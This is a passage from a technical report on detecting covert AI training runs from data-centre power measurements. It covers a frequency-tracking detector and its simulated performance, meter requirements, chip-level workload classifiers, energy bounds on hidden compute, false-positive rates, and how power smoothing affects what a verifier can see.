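N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the position of the chosen frequency in frame j, and λ is the penalty for moving by one position, which the paper sets to 1. A path's score is the sum of its contrast over all frames, minus the penalties for changing frequency.

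If a line ten times the median moves up one position and stays there, following it subtracts 1 from the path's score once and adds 2.3 in every later frame, so the path moves. If a random spike of the same height appears two positions away for one frame, moving there and back would subtract 4 and add only 2.3, so the path stays where it is. A steady or slowly drifting line therefore gets a high score, and scattered noise doesn't.

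There are 23³⁶ possible paths, or about 10⁴⁹. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. In each frame it keeps only the best path leading to each frequency, so every new frame takes 23 × 23 = 529 comparisons, and the whole record takes about 18,500.

Even pure noise gets a positive score, because the search always picks the most favourable path. One simulated inference record scored 0.73. The paper's threshold is about 0.91, the score that 1% of simulated inference records exceed.

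### Results on simulated data centres

Each test record covers 300 seconds at 20 readings a second. The training records simulate the site described earlier, with one dominant run and eight small jobs. The comparison records replace the dominant run with inference and keep the small jobs. The researchers simulated 200 records of each kind at every level of drift they tested.

The tracker found every training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz (measured as a standard deviation). It found 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz, all at a 1% false-alarm rate. The researchers compared it with three other tests:

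- A spectral matched filter looks for the tallest peak in the band, using segments of about 51 seconds. It found 98% of runs with a fixed cadence, but 59% at 0.1 Hz of drift and 23% at 0.4 Hz.
- The multitaper F-test looks for a wave that keeps perfect time throughout the record. It never found more than 3% of runs. With Ko and Zhu's 10% variation in iteration length, a run is typically half a cycle out of step after about 25 iterations, or 28 seconds at 0.9 Hz.
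- An approximation to the best possible test, which uses the true average spectra of both kinds of record, found every run. A real verifier wouldn't have those spectra, so it serves only as a ceiling. The tracker came within four percentage points of it.

The matched filter could fail in practice, because the 20% loss of throughput considered earlier shifts a 0.9 Hz line by more than the drift that cut the filter's detection rate to 59%.

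The 1% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate. Two of the 200 comparison records exceeded the threshold, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 3.6%.

The false-alarm rate also applies to each five-minute record. A day contains 288 records, so a site that does no training would trigger about three false alarms a day. To deal with this, the paper combines evidence across records. It compares each record's score with those of 5,000 simulated inference records and calculates p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. It then converts p into a multiplier, 1/(2√p), and raises the alarm when the running product of the multipliers passes 1,000.

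For an innocent site, the multiplier averages 1, so the product of the multipliers doesn't tend to grow. If a record outscores all 5,000 simulated ones, its multiplier is about 35, and two such records in a row give 1,250. An undisguised training run could therefore set off the alarm within ten minutes. When the researchers simulated 2,000 innocent sites for a day, three (0.15%) triggered an alarm, close to the intended 0.1%. The guarantee assumes that one record's false alarm doesn't make the next more likely, and that might not be true at a real site with equipment that cycles for weeks.

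These results apply to operators who do not try to hide their training. Reshaping the workload reduced detection in some cases, but it required a lot of extra compute.

### The minimum meter

The tracker keeps about 90% or more of its detection power if the meter takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, and at one every two seconds the tracker did no better than chance. With 20 readings a second but a one-second averaging window, detection fell to 32%, because a one-second average cancels a 1 Hz wave completely.

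The tracker needs only two readings a second, which is surprisingly few because that rate can only resolve rhythms below 1 Hz, and half of the assumed training band lies above that. Aliasing moves the faster rhythms to lower frequencies that are still in the search band, so the tracker finds them there. Many meters filter out fast changes before sampling to prevent aliasing, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

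Detection also requires the training rhythm to pass through the equipment between the chips and the meter. In simulation, detection barely changed when the power system removed half the swing around the training cadence, but it fell to between 45% and 63% when the system removed 90% or more near 1.0 to 1.2 Hz. The next section covers storage that flattens the load altogether.

Most of the instruments described earlier fall short of this standard:

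| Instrument | Readings | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | One average every 5 to 60 minutes | No |
| Control-room telemetry | One every few seconds | No |
| Meta's rack power supplies | One-second averages, logged every few seconds | No |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30 or 60 a second | Yes |

A fast meter may not help if the rhythm lies outside the search band, as with Dominion's 0.2 Hz cycle and the 0.045 Hz dips that Jensen and colleagues found. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. A search at 0.045 Hz would need frames of about 320 seconds to fit as many cycles into each frame as the tracker has at 0.9 Hz. The full record would take about 1.6 hours, which is short compared with a run that lasts for weeks.

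### What the simulations leave out

Every record in these tests came from the training and inference models described earlier. Ko and Zhu could compare their training model with real traces only qualitatively, and the researchers haven't checked their inference model against measurements. They plan to repeat the work with a real multi-GPU training run and an external meter.

The bigger problem for telling training from industry is that the threshold is meant to separate training from inference. Nobody calibrated it on a Bitcoin mine, a smelter or a furnace, and it could perform quite differently on each.

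If a bitcoin mine's machines vary independently, their combined noise has no line, much like the simulated inference, so the tracker should usually score the mine below the threshold. The mine's noise is far smaller than inference noise, but this shouldn't affect the score because the contrast map measures everything relative to the median.

An arc furnace could cause a false alarm without having any rhythm, because its fluctuations are usually stronger at low frequencies. If their power falls with the square of frequency, the lowest frequency in the search band, about 0.31 Hz, would have roughly ten times the power of the middle one, 1 Hz. After allowing for random noise, the contrast at 0.31 Hz would typically be about 2, more than double the threshold of 0.91, so the best path could score high by staying at the bottom of the band. This calculation is rough, but it shows why a verifier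 would have to recalibrate the threshold on real furnaces or first correct each spectrum for its overall slope.

The tracker's score doesn't depend on a line's absolute size, so a welding machine with a 1 MW line in an otherwise steady plant could score as high as a training run with a 17 MW line. A verifier would also need to measure the line in megawatts.

Bashir and colleagues write that even the largest industrial loads are "slow-moving base load" without the synchronised, second-scale swings of AI training. This fairly describes a smelter but not an arc furnace, so a strong fluctuation near 1 Hz does not necessarily point to AI. Their claim is a general observation, not the result of testing a detector.

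The closest published work doesn't show how well a detector can pick out training. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) compares programs that imitate cryptocurrency mining and training on a single GPU. The mining program drew a steady 87 watts and the training program 349 watts. However, the training program was a continuous matrix multiplication with no iterations, and real mining machines run close to full power, so the comparison is a poor guide to a mine's load profile. *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (2026) describes a detector that uses power measurements from several data centres, again with simulated loads, to determine whether the sites' power swings are correlated. That is useful to a grid operator, but it doesn't identify what any one site is computing.

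### Loads that imitate training

The tracker detects a persistent rhythm, and training is only one possible cause. The researchers tested this on seven further simulated loads, five of which were not training. They used three classifiers that combine several features of the power record, such as the tracker's score, the strength of any harmonics and the shape of the average cycle. On ordinary training and inference, all three made a perfect separation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they also labelled nearly every one of the five other loads as training:

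| Load that is not training | Share of records labelled as training |
|---|---|
| Full training computation that discards each update | 100% |
| Gradient calculation with no update to the model | 97 to 100% |
| Non-AI program with a similar cycle | 100% |
| A power controller oscillating at 0.4 Hz | 100% |
| Inference with requests arriving in regular waves | 100% |

No detector can distinguish two loads whose power records are statistically identical. Its decision depends only on the record, so it will flag both equally often. Knowing the size of the load doesn't help, because many operations that each use little energy can draw the same power as fewer operations that each use more.

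The first load in the table is mostly of theoretical interest, since few operators would pay for training and throw the result away. The controller and the regular waves of requests are more worrying, because a compliant data centre could produce either. The researchers measured a fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. The card's own power management produced it whenever the load varied over time.

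That range includes the 0.40 Hz rhythm Dominion recorded, but power management is an unlikely explanation because the controllers on separate cards should oscillate independently. If 77,000 cards each swung by 15 W either way, the square-root rule gives a total of about 4 kW, while Dominion's site swung by 10 to 15 MW.

Gravitational-wave observatories have a similar problem with their own equipment, so they keep lists of known instrumental lines to disregard. The paper suggests that a verifier could do the same for each facility, which would require enough access to measure the equipment while no training is running. At a steelworks or cement plant, the list would also have to include the cyclic machinery described earlier.

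### Measuring closer to the chips

Detectors that measure individual chips have been tested on real hardware running both AI and non-AI programs. They get a much cleaner signal than a site meter, but they only help a verifier who can already get into the building.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. They took 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models left out of its training data. The most recognisable sign of training was the optimizer update, which is quieter than the rest of the iteration because the chip is mostly waiting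 for memory.

The 25 non-AI workloads included matrix multiplication, sorting, Fourier transforms, memory copying and an idle chip, but no hashing or mining. The accuracy therefore doesn't show how the classifier would label a GPU mining cryptocurrency, and a bitcoin mine's specialised machines are even less like anything in its data.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training with Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their random forest classifier told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When they left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data and tested on it, accuracy was at least 99.4% for every model.

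The data include 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining, the closest thing to a test on real mining. But those runs were on GPUs, and the main accuracy figure combines mining with rendering, scientific computing and idle chips. Bitcoin machines don't have Nvidia's counters, so the classifier can't run on them.

The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training windows as training. At that rate, an honest operator running inference on 10,000 chips would have about 300 of them flagged at any moment. A verifier would have to combine readings across chips and over time, as the tracker does, before accusing an operator.

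As in the site-level work, disguising training made it harder to detect in some cases. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier identified 43% to 87% of the hardest disguised workloads when its training data did not include that kind of disguise.

A verifier can also detect training without a model of what training looks like, by flagging anything that differs from permitted work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a model only to recordings of the current of one H200 doing its permitted work, which was inference and idling. The check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

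The monitor's weakness is its reference recording. If the recording leaves out a permitted activity, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly, but the verifier at least knows that something is wrong. If the recording isn't a clean sample of permitted work, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure. Kimpson suggests regularly testing the monitor on known training, though he found that this doesn't expose every such failure.

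This approach might work better for monitoring a declared bitcoin mine than for finding training. A mine has few normal states, so an inspector could record each one and later look for departures from them. However, Kimpson's non-AI workloads didn't include mining, and his probe was on one chip, so it's unclear whether the approach would work at a mine's grid connection.

| Method | What it measures | Access it needs | Tested on mining? |
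|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulated power at a site or rack meter | A meter on the site's supply | No |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one GPU | A probe inside the server, probably with continuous on-site monitoring | No |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nvidia's on-chip counters | Counters and software that the operator can't falsify | On GPUs only |
| Kimpson | Current to one GPU | A probe inside the server and a trustworthy recording of permitted work | No |

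Rahman and Tajdari's requirement is hard to meet because an operator who controls the software could report false readings. To prevent this, the chip would need a protected way to read its counters, a signature on the data it sends and a way to prove that nobody has altered the monitoring software. A clamp on a cable avoids this problem because the verifier owns the clamp, but someone has to install and guard it.

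### Why total energy is a weak limit

The methods above try to identify the kind of computation. Wasil and colleagues proposed using energy to estimate the amount of computation, and Baker and colleagues proposed checking an operator's declared jobs against a meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared computation could escape such a check, assuming that the meter is perfect and that the AI chip did run its declared work.

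This is difficult because the energy used by one arithmetic operation varies with the number format, the data, where the data are stored and the chip's voltage. On an A100, the measured energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of 25. Even when the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A chip's power use apart from arithmetic also varied, by about 41 watts.

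The verifier has to accept any energy total that honest work could have produced. If the declared work actually cost less than the maximum, the difference is room for hidden work. The hidden amount also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Together these give an upper limit:

β = min [ h · (r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔP₀/(r_cov · F), (1 − h) · γ ]

β is the largest hidden computation the meter can't exclude, as a share of what the chip could do in the declared format. The share of that capacity used by declared work is h. The declared work costs between r_lo and r_hi per operation, and r_cov is the lowest cost of a hidden operation, 0.51 picojoules. ΔP₀ is the 41-watt uncertainty, F is the chip's top speed of 312 trillion operations a second, and γ allows for hidden work in a format that runs faster, here by a factor of 2.

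As h rises, the energy limit loosens, because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy it uses, but the time limit tightens. The worst case is at h = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16 (0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26 for energy and 0.58 × 2 for time). The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work greater than the chip's entire declared-format capacity.

The figure of 1.16 assumes that every uncertainty favours the operator at once, which real hardware may not allow. In experiments, the researchers hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while its total energy use still looked consistent with honest operation. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

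The limit falls to 0.059 only under several conditions. The verifier has to re-run the declared work on its own hardware and measure nearly the same energy use. It also has to observe the chip's clock speed, which no currently deployable method can do. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 1. The hidden work has to resemble two types of AI computation that the researchers measured, and the chip can't have been cold during the test.

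The 100 MW data centre in the earlier example holds about 77,000 H100s. If they behaved like the A100 in these experiments, which nobody has shown, a share of 0.41 would equal the full output of about 32,000 chips, and 0.059 would equal about 4,500. The researchers measured single A100s using the chips' built-in energy counters. A meter on the site's supply would also measure cooling and conversion losses, which would increase the uncertainty.

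None of this arithmetic applies to a declared smelter or bitcoin mine, because it starts from a known number of AI chips.

### How many innocent sites a search would flag

Even a good detector can produce mostly false leads when its target is rare. The following numbers are illustrative because nobody has counted how many large loads have a training-like cycle.

Suppose a country has 1,000 large loads and one of them conceals a training run. About 20 of the others (2%) have a similar cycle because of repetitive machinery, periodic inference or small training jobs that the rules allow. The detector will probably flag nearly all of these, as the control loads suggest, and the covert run too. Each flagged site then has about a 1 in 21 chance of being the covert run.

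The result depends mostly on how common these cycles are:

| Innocent loads with a training-like cycle | Innocent flags | Chance that a flagged site is the covert run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 2 | 1 in 3 |
| 2% | about 20 | 1 in 21 |
| 10% | about 100 | 1 in 101 |

Random false alarms add to these numbers. At a 1% rate per five-minute record, checking each site once would flag about ten more. Combining a day of records would cut that to about one, if the 0.1% rate from the simulations held. Watching longer wouldn't remove the 20, because their cycles are real and continue all day.

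A different kind of evidence would help more. Suppose a verifier checks the size of each line in megawatts, the site's connection application and its response to electricity prices, and these checks together clear 90% of innocent sites but only 10% of covert runs. The number of innocent sites flagged would then fall from 20 to 2, and the covert run would have a 90% chance of staying on the list. Even without those checks, inspecting 21 sites is far more practical than inspecting 1,000.

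A flag from the detector is more convincing when the verifier already suspects a particular site. If other intelligence puts the chance of covert training there at 1 in 5, the odds of training are 1 to 4. With the same illustrative numbers, the detector flags 96% of training runs and about 3% of innocent sites, so a flag multiplies those odds by 32. That raises them to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

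Searching for smaller sites makes the problem worse. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 100 kilowatts. If 2% of those had a training-like cycle, they would produce 200 to 600 false positives, not counting shops, hospitals and factories that draw the same power.

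## Whether power smoothing removes the training signal

A detector can only follow a training rhythm that reaches the meter, and operators of large AI sites increasingly try to smooth it out before it does. They usually do this because the power swings damage equipment and utilities have begun to limit them, not to evade verifiers. Smoothing just enough to satisfy a utility can leave a rhythm that a fast meter records easily. Complete smoothing removes the rhythm from the grid meter, so a verifier has to rely on slower events or measure inside the site.

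### Why operators smooth

Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* draws on Bloomberg's interviews with more than three dozen people who work on power and data centres. Almost all of them said the physical stress was evident. Several described small gas engines whose cranks had broken off. One unnamed person said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks, and that batteries now relieve the strain on them. The head of GeoPura, which provides hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth power, reported cracked turbines at much smaller British sites. Some of the people Malik names sell smoothing equipment.

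The damage is plausible, though, because a site's own generators are far smaller than a grid's. The worked example's 17 MW wave moves the frequency of a Texas-sized grid by about 0.6 millihertz. If the same site ran on a 150 MW gas plant whose spinning parts stored 0.6 gigawatt-seconds of energy, the same formula gives a swing of 0.15 Hz in each direction. The turbines would speed up and slow down by that much almost once a second for weeks.

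Power stations on the public grid face a different risk, which is that load swings can twist their turbine shafts, as some arc furnaces can. In *Large Load Performance Requirements*, Rashwan and Meridji (2026) modelled an AI site near a 900 megavolt-ampere generator whose shaft naturally twists at 14 Hz. They made the site's demand oscillate by about 200 MW at 1 Hz and 50 MW at 14 Hz, and the torque on the shaft grew to four times its reference value. Steel can withstand small torques indefinitely but larger ones only for a limited number of cycles. Their sample fatigue curve levels off at about ten million cycles, which a 14 Hz swing reaches in eight days. However, the 50 MW at 14 Hz is an assumption, and the 100 MW of accelerators in the worked example would produce less than 1 MW at that frequency.

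### What utilities allow

The clearest published limit comes from Southern Company, which owns utilities in Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi. Cheerla reports it from the May 2026 version of the company's technical requirements for large loads. A site's active power at the point of connection may contain at most 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, and at most 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz. The company evaluates this in frequency bins 0.1 Hz wide. Fuller (2026), in *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective*, explains that the company chose the two bands because groups of generators swing against each other in the lower one and turbine shafts twist in the upper one. The company has signed contracts for 10 GW of large loads, so the cap could affect many sites.

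Neither Cheerla nor Fuller defines the megawatts. They could mean the amplitude of the wave, its full range from trough to peak, or its root-mean-square (RMS) value, which is the amplitude divided by √2. The choice matters, and so does the regularity of the iterations, because an irregular rhythm spreads over more than one bin. With Ko and Zhu's 10% variation in iteration length, about two-thirds of the fundamental's variance falls in a 0.1 Hz bin centred on it. The worked example would then measure as follows, without any smoothing:

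| Meaning of "MW" | Iterations vary by 10% | Iterations vary by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| RMS value | just under 10 MW | 12 MW |
| Amplitude | 14 MW | 17 MW |
| Trough to peak | 28 MW | 34 MW |

On the loosest reading of the cap, an irregular 100 MW training run could comply without smoothing its power at all. The rest of this section treats the cap as a limit on amplitude and assumes that the whole fundamental falls in one frequency bin.

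Because the cap is a fixed number of megawatts, it affects large runs much more than small ones. A run with the worked example's proportions reaches a 10 MW amplitude at about 59 MW of accelerators, so a smaller one needs no smoothing. A run with 1,000 MW of accelerators would have to cut its amplitude by 94%.

Other operators write their limits in different units, mostly as ramp rates:

| Operator | Limit on swings or ramps | Status in 2026 |
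|---|---|---|
| Southern Company | 10 MW at 0.1 to 5 Hz, 2.5 MW at 5 to 55 Hz | In use |
| American Transmission Company (upper Midwest) | For loads above 200 MW, changes of less than 25 MW within 5 seconds; changes above 50 MW no faster than 0.5 MW per second | Final |
| Alberta | 10 MW per minute; oscillations below 16 kW per 100 milliseconds and 160 kW in total | Final, but these figures come from the 2025 draft |
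| Energinet (Denmark) | 60 MW per minute | In force |
| Fingrid (Finland) | At most 50 MW per minute; no cyclic power fluctuation | Draft |
| TenneT (Germany) | No ramp limit; compensation equipment for loads that could cause oscillations | Final, but written for hydrogen plants |
| Texas and Ontario | No ramp limit as of February | Not applicable |

Most of these figures come from Rashwan and Meridji. The status of most rules comes from ESIG's *Large Load Performance Requirements*, a web page that tracks them and has the same title as the report. The American Transmission Company's rule is less strict than it looks because, as Meier and colleagues note, a customer can use studies to justify an exception. A site that swung by the full 25 MW would still have a 14 MW spectral line.

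Alberta's draft is by far the strictest. Its ramp limit of 10 MW per minute equals 16.7 kW per 100 milliseconds, so its oscillation limit of 16 kW per 100 milliseconds is almost the same rate, applied over a much shorter interval. An operator couldn't comply by averaging its swings over a minute. A 0.9 Hz wave limited to that rate would have an amplitude of at most 28 kW, about the same as the bitcoin mine's 30 kW of random variation. But Rashwan and Meridji list the oscillation limit among those for 3 to 60 Hz, so it may not apply to a one-second cycle.

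Rashwan and Meridji recommend banning forced oscillations. If a grid operator allows some cycling, they recommend that it protect the grid's natural frequencies, which they list as 0.16 to 0.32 Hz in the eastern United States, 0.62 to 0.73 Hz in Texas and 0.20 to 0.90 Hz in the west. Dominion's most common rhythm, 0.2 Hz, is within the eastern range. Such a rule would encourage AI operators to shift their cycling to an unprotected frequency, where the spectral line could be as strong as before.

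Limits on power swings could also help a verifier, because a utility has to record the spectrum to enforce a cap in 0.1 Hz bins. Rashwan and Meridji recommend that large loads install recorders taking at least 100 samples a second and keep the data for 20 days. If a declared warehouse showed 9 MW swings near 0.9 Hz for weeks, it would comply with Southern Company's rule, but the swings would still need an explanation.

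### Filling the low phase with extra work

The cheapest method to install is software that keeps the chips busy when they would otherwise be idle. In Meta's version, described by Ardestani and colleagues, a small program runs continuously on every GPU beside the training job. It performs meaningless calculations on the GPU's matrix-multiplication circuits, using only data held in registers, so it takes no memory from the job. The program also times its own instructions. If they slow down, the training job probably needs the same circuits, so the program stops using them.

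The engineers considered starting the extra work only when power was about to dip. That would have required substantial changes to PyTorch, the software framework that runs the training, or faster power monitoring than Meta has. The version they chose needs only one setting and slows training by less than 3%. They report that it "completely mitigated" the training pulses on a region-scale training cluster.

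That phrase probably overstates the result for a verifier's purposes. A remaining 100 kW ripple would be invisible on a plot scaled to 100 MW, but a spectral line of that size would be easy to find beside a bitcoin mine. The program also draws at most about 800 watts per GPU, while Meta allows each GPU 1,020 watts. If the chips drew 1,020 watts while computing and 800 while communicating, the load from 83,000 of them would still swing by 18 MW. They may draw less than their limit while computing, which would make the swing smaller.

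In the worked example, filling the dips completely would hold the accelerators at 100 MW instead of letting them average 89.5 MW. The extra 10.5 MW is about 12% more energy, or 252 megawatt-hours a day, which costs $12,600 at $50 per megawatt-hour. A 3% slowdown would probably cost more, because it is equivalent to losing about 4,300 of the 143,000 H100s that 100 MW can supply. Deeper dips take more energy to fill. If power fell by 80% in each communication phase instead of 30%, full flattening would add 28 MW to a 72 MW average, an increase of 39%.

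Chip firmware can do something similar without help from the training software, through a power floor or a ramp limit. A power floor keeps the chip's power above a set level while a job is running, by burning energy when necessary. A ramp limit restricts how quickly the chip's power can change. If power in the worked example's accelerators could fall by only 20 MW per second, it would drop by about 8 MW in the 0.39 seconds before computing resumed. A limit on how fast power can rise slows computing instead of using extra energy, since the chips can't return to full speed at once. Jensen and colleagues write that Nvidia's GB300 rack system limits the rise at start-up and supports a gradual fall at the end of a job.

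Operators don't have to fill the dips completely to meet a cap, and partial filling is much cheaper:

| Power floor | Dip that remains | Line at 0.9 Hz | Extra average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (falls to 70 MW) | 30 MW | 17 MW | 0 |
| 82 MW | 18 MW | 10 MW | 4.3 MW (5%) |
| 90 MW | 10 MW | 5.7 MW | 7 MW (8%) |
| 100 MW | 0 | 0 | 10.5 MW (12%) |

An operator who only wants to meet Southern Company's cap would stop near 82 MW, at less than half the cost of full flattening. That leaves a 10 MW line, more than 300 times the mine's 30 kW. The cap also starts at 0.1 Hz, so it doesn't cover slower rhythms such as the 0.045 Hz dips in Jensen and colleagues' trace.

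### Storing the energy instead

Storage avoids most of the waste by absorbing power during the low phase and returning it during the high phase. To hold the worked example at its 89.5 MW average, the storage has to absorb 19.5 MW for 0.39 seconds in each iteration. That is 7.6 MJ (2.1 kWh) about 78,000 times a day, or 164 MWh in total. If each round trip loses a tenth of the energy, the loss averages 0.7 MW, a fifteenth of what dummy calculations would use.

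The constant cycling wears out batteries. A 20 megawatt-hour battery would go through the equivalent of about eight full charges a day, and a 2 megawatt-hour one about 82. If a battery lasted 6,000 full charges, which is fairly typical for lithium cells, the larger would wear out in two years and the smaller in 73 days. Shallow cycles usually do less harm than this assumes. Still, the Uptime Institute, which advises data centres on reliability, reports that operators have sometimes had to replace smoothing batteries within months or even weeks (Malik doesn't give their sizes). Supercapacitors tolerate far more cycles, often around a million. A 2.1 kWh supercapacitor would reach a million in 13 days here, so designers have to use much larger ones and only a little of their capacity each time.

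The capacitors that Nvidia builds into the GB300's power shelves can remove fast ripple inside the compute phase, but they are too small to smooth the one-second cycle much. Jensen and colleagues say the capacitors cover transients of up to 60 milliseconds, less than a sixth of the communication phase.

Jensen and colleagues' own system, EasyRider, puts a filter and a battery between each rack and the rest of the building. The filter handles changes shorter than about 50 milliseconds, and the battery handles the slower ones. Its electronics respond directly to changes in the rack's current, whereas a battery that waits for software readings could take up to a second to react, by which time a 0.39-second dip would be over. The battery current, i_B, follows

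di_B/dt + β · i_B + di_R/dt = 0

Here i_R is the rack's current and β is the fastest change the grid operator allows, as a fraction of the rack's maximum power per second. If the rack's demand suddenly drops, the battery's charging current rises by the same amount, so the total drawn from the grid doesn't change at that instant. The charging current then decays at a rate set by β, and the total gradually falls to the rack's new level.

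The total therefore behaves like the output of a simple low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. A swing of frequency f keeps this share of its size:

β / √(β² + (2πf)²)

In their test, power drawn from the grid took about 40 seconds to settle after the rack's demand dropped by 80%, which would fit a β of about 0.1. If β is 0.1, 1.8% of a 0.9 Hz oscillation reaches the grid, and the worked example's line shrinks from 17 MW to 0.3 MW. An oscillation with a five-second period, like Dominion's, would keep 8% of its size, and one with a 22-second period would keep 33%. If the 22-second oscillation also started at 17 MW, 5.7 MW would reach the grid.

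A 0.3 MW line in a 100 MW load may still be detectable. The filter weakens the chips' random fluctuations near 0.9 Hz by the same proportion as the line, so only fluctuations from other sources can mask it. If the cooling and other equipment varied randomly by 1 MW, spread evenly from 0 to 10 Hz, the line's density would still be about four times the background's. These figures assume that thousands of batteries follow the equation exactly, but Jensen and colleagues tested only a 10 kW prototype, about a tenth of the power of a modern AI rack.

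A single large battery at the substation can smooth the power the whole site draws from the grid. Jensen and colleagues object that it is expensive, that a fault in it would expose the grid to the site's full power swings, and that the building's own wiring still carries those swings. They are promoting a competing design, but the last objection holds regardless, because the battery is upstream of that wiring.

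| Method | Line left in the worked example | Extra power | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy calculations | From 17 MW down to almost none, depending on how far the dips are filled | Up to 10.5 MW | One large Meta cluster, and others that Malik doesn't name |
| Firmware floor or ramp limit | Same | Same | Some support in Nvidia's GB300 racks |
| Capacitors in the rack | Nearly all of the 17 MW | Small | Nvidia's GB300 racks |
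| Battery in each rack | About 0.3 MW with EasyRider's equation | Roughly 0.7 MW | EasyRider is a 10 kW prototype |
| Battery at the substation | Depends on its controls | Roughly 0.7 MW | Reportedly common enough to wear out, but no public count |

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many sites use each method. Several of Malik's interviewees said that new AI data centres install too little smoothing equipment because their owners are in a hurry. Cheerla reviewed published methods of protecting the grid and found that researchers had tested GPU ramp limits and site batteries only in simulation, though some simulations used measured GPU power. For rack-level buffers, they had built hardware prototypes.

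A fast meter installed today would probably still detect the cadence at many training sites, especially those with up to about 100 MW of accelerators. Detection will become less likely if more utilities adopt limits like Alberta's.

### What complete smoothing leaves behind

An operator could remove the line entirely by filling every dip or by running a large enough battery with precise controls. The site's load would then be as flat as a smelter's from second to second. Its starts, stops and failures would be much harder to flatten, because they last longer:

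| What the storage has to hide | Energy for 100 MW of accelerators |
|---|---|
| The dip in one iteration | 2.1 kWh |
| A 30-second checkpoint with an 80 MW drop | 670 kWh |
| A 20-minute restart after a crash, with the same drop | 27 megawatt-hours |

Storage sized for the one-second cycle would fill up within moments of a crash. A battery of tens of megawatt-hours could absorb power until training restarted, but only if the operator kept most of it empty. Dummy calculations are a cheaper way to hide the crash, since the chips are idle anyway, but the program running them would crash too if it started and stopped with the training job.

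Ramp limits make these events more gradual but do not remove them. At the American Transmission Company's limit of 0.5 MW per second, a 100 MW job would take at least 200 seconds to reach full power. A billing meter would still record the change, so interruptions would remain a sign of one large job. Some sites may also be offline more than verifiers expect. Malik quotes a person in data-centre finance as saying that some facilities run closer to 80% of the time, which would mean 73 days a year offline.

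Smoothing also doesn't make an AI site respond to electricity prices the way a bitcoin mine does, so price response remains just as useful for telling them apart.

The storage may provide the most specific evidence. The power flowing into the battery is the difference between what the site draws from the grid and what the chips use, so if the grid side is perfectly flat, a record of the battery's power contains the whole 17 MW wave at 0.9 Hz, inverted. A utility may meter a large battery separately if it also sells services to the grid, and the manufacturer may have records of how heavily the customer uses it. Even monthly totals would help, because a battery that stores cheap power for the evening typically completes one or two full cycles a day, and eight a day would indicate a load that cycles much faster.

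An honest AI company has to smooth its power to protect its turbines or meet the utility's rules, so a flat load profile is not evidence that an operator is hiding anything. If nearly all training sites in a region smooth, finding one that does barely changes the odds that it is breaking an agreement. Smoothing equipment is more informative at a site declared as a bitcoin mine, because mining machines have no one-second cycle to smooth. A verifier would more likely learn of that equipment from the connection application than from the load profile.

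### Metering behind the storage

The power swing remains on the chips' side of the storage, so a verifier with the operator's consent can measure it there. This is fairly easy if the site has one battery at the substation. Meta's 150 MW site, for example, has five buildings of about 30 MW each. If such a site relied on a substation battery, five fast meters on the lines into the buildings would record the unsmoothed load.

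Storage in the racks greatly increases the number of meters needed. Jensen and colleagues designed EasyRider so that all the equipment upstream of the rack, including the building's backup power systems and the substation, carries only the smoothed load. Meters on the building lines would therefore miss most of the swing in power. At 36 GPUs per rack, Meta's 83,000 GPUs fill about 2,300 racks, and each would need its own meter between the battery and the servers. Where the capacitors or batteries are inside the rack's power shelf, the meter has to go on the conductors inside the rack.

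A verifier could meter only a sample of racks, because every rack in a synchronised job draws power in the same rhythm. If a hidden job used a tenth of the racks, metering 44 chosen at random would give a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The verifier would have to choose the racks without warning, since the operator could otherwise move the job.

Metering behind the smoothing doesn't work when the chips do the smoothing, because dummy calculations or a firmware power floor fill the dips in the load even on the cable that feeds a single GPU. A probe that samples millions of times a second, like Gargiulo and Kulp's, might still distinguish dummy work from real work by finer detail in the power signal, but their 97% accuracy doesn't show how well it would do when smoothing runs during training.

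A single setting turns on Meta's smoother, so a simpler check would be for an inspector to ask the operator to run without it for a few minutes, if the utility agreed to tolerate the swings. A strong line near 1 Hz would then be hard to explain as ordinary inference. Finding no such line would be weaker evidence, because an operator with time to prepare could pause the training run first.
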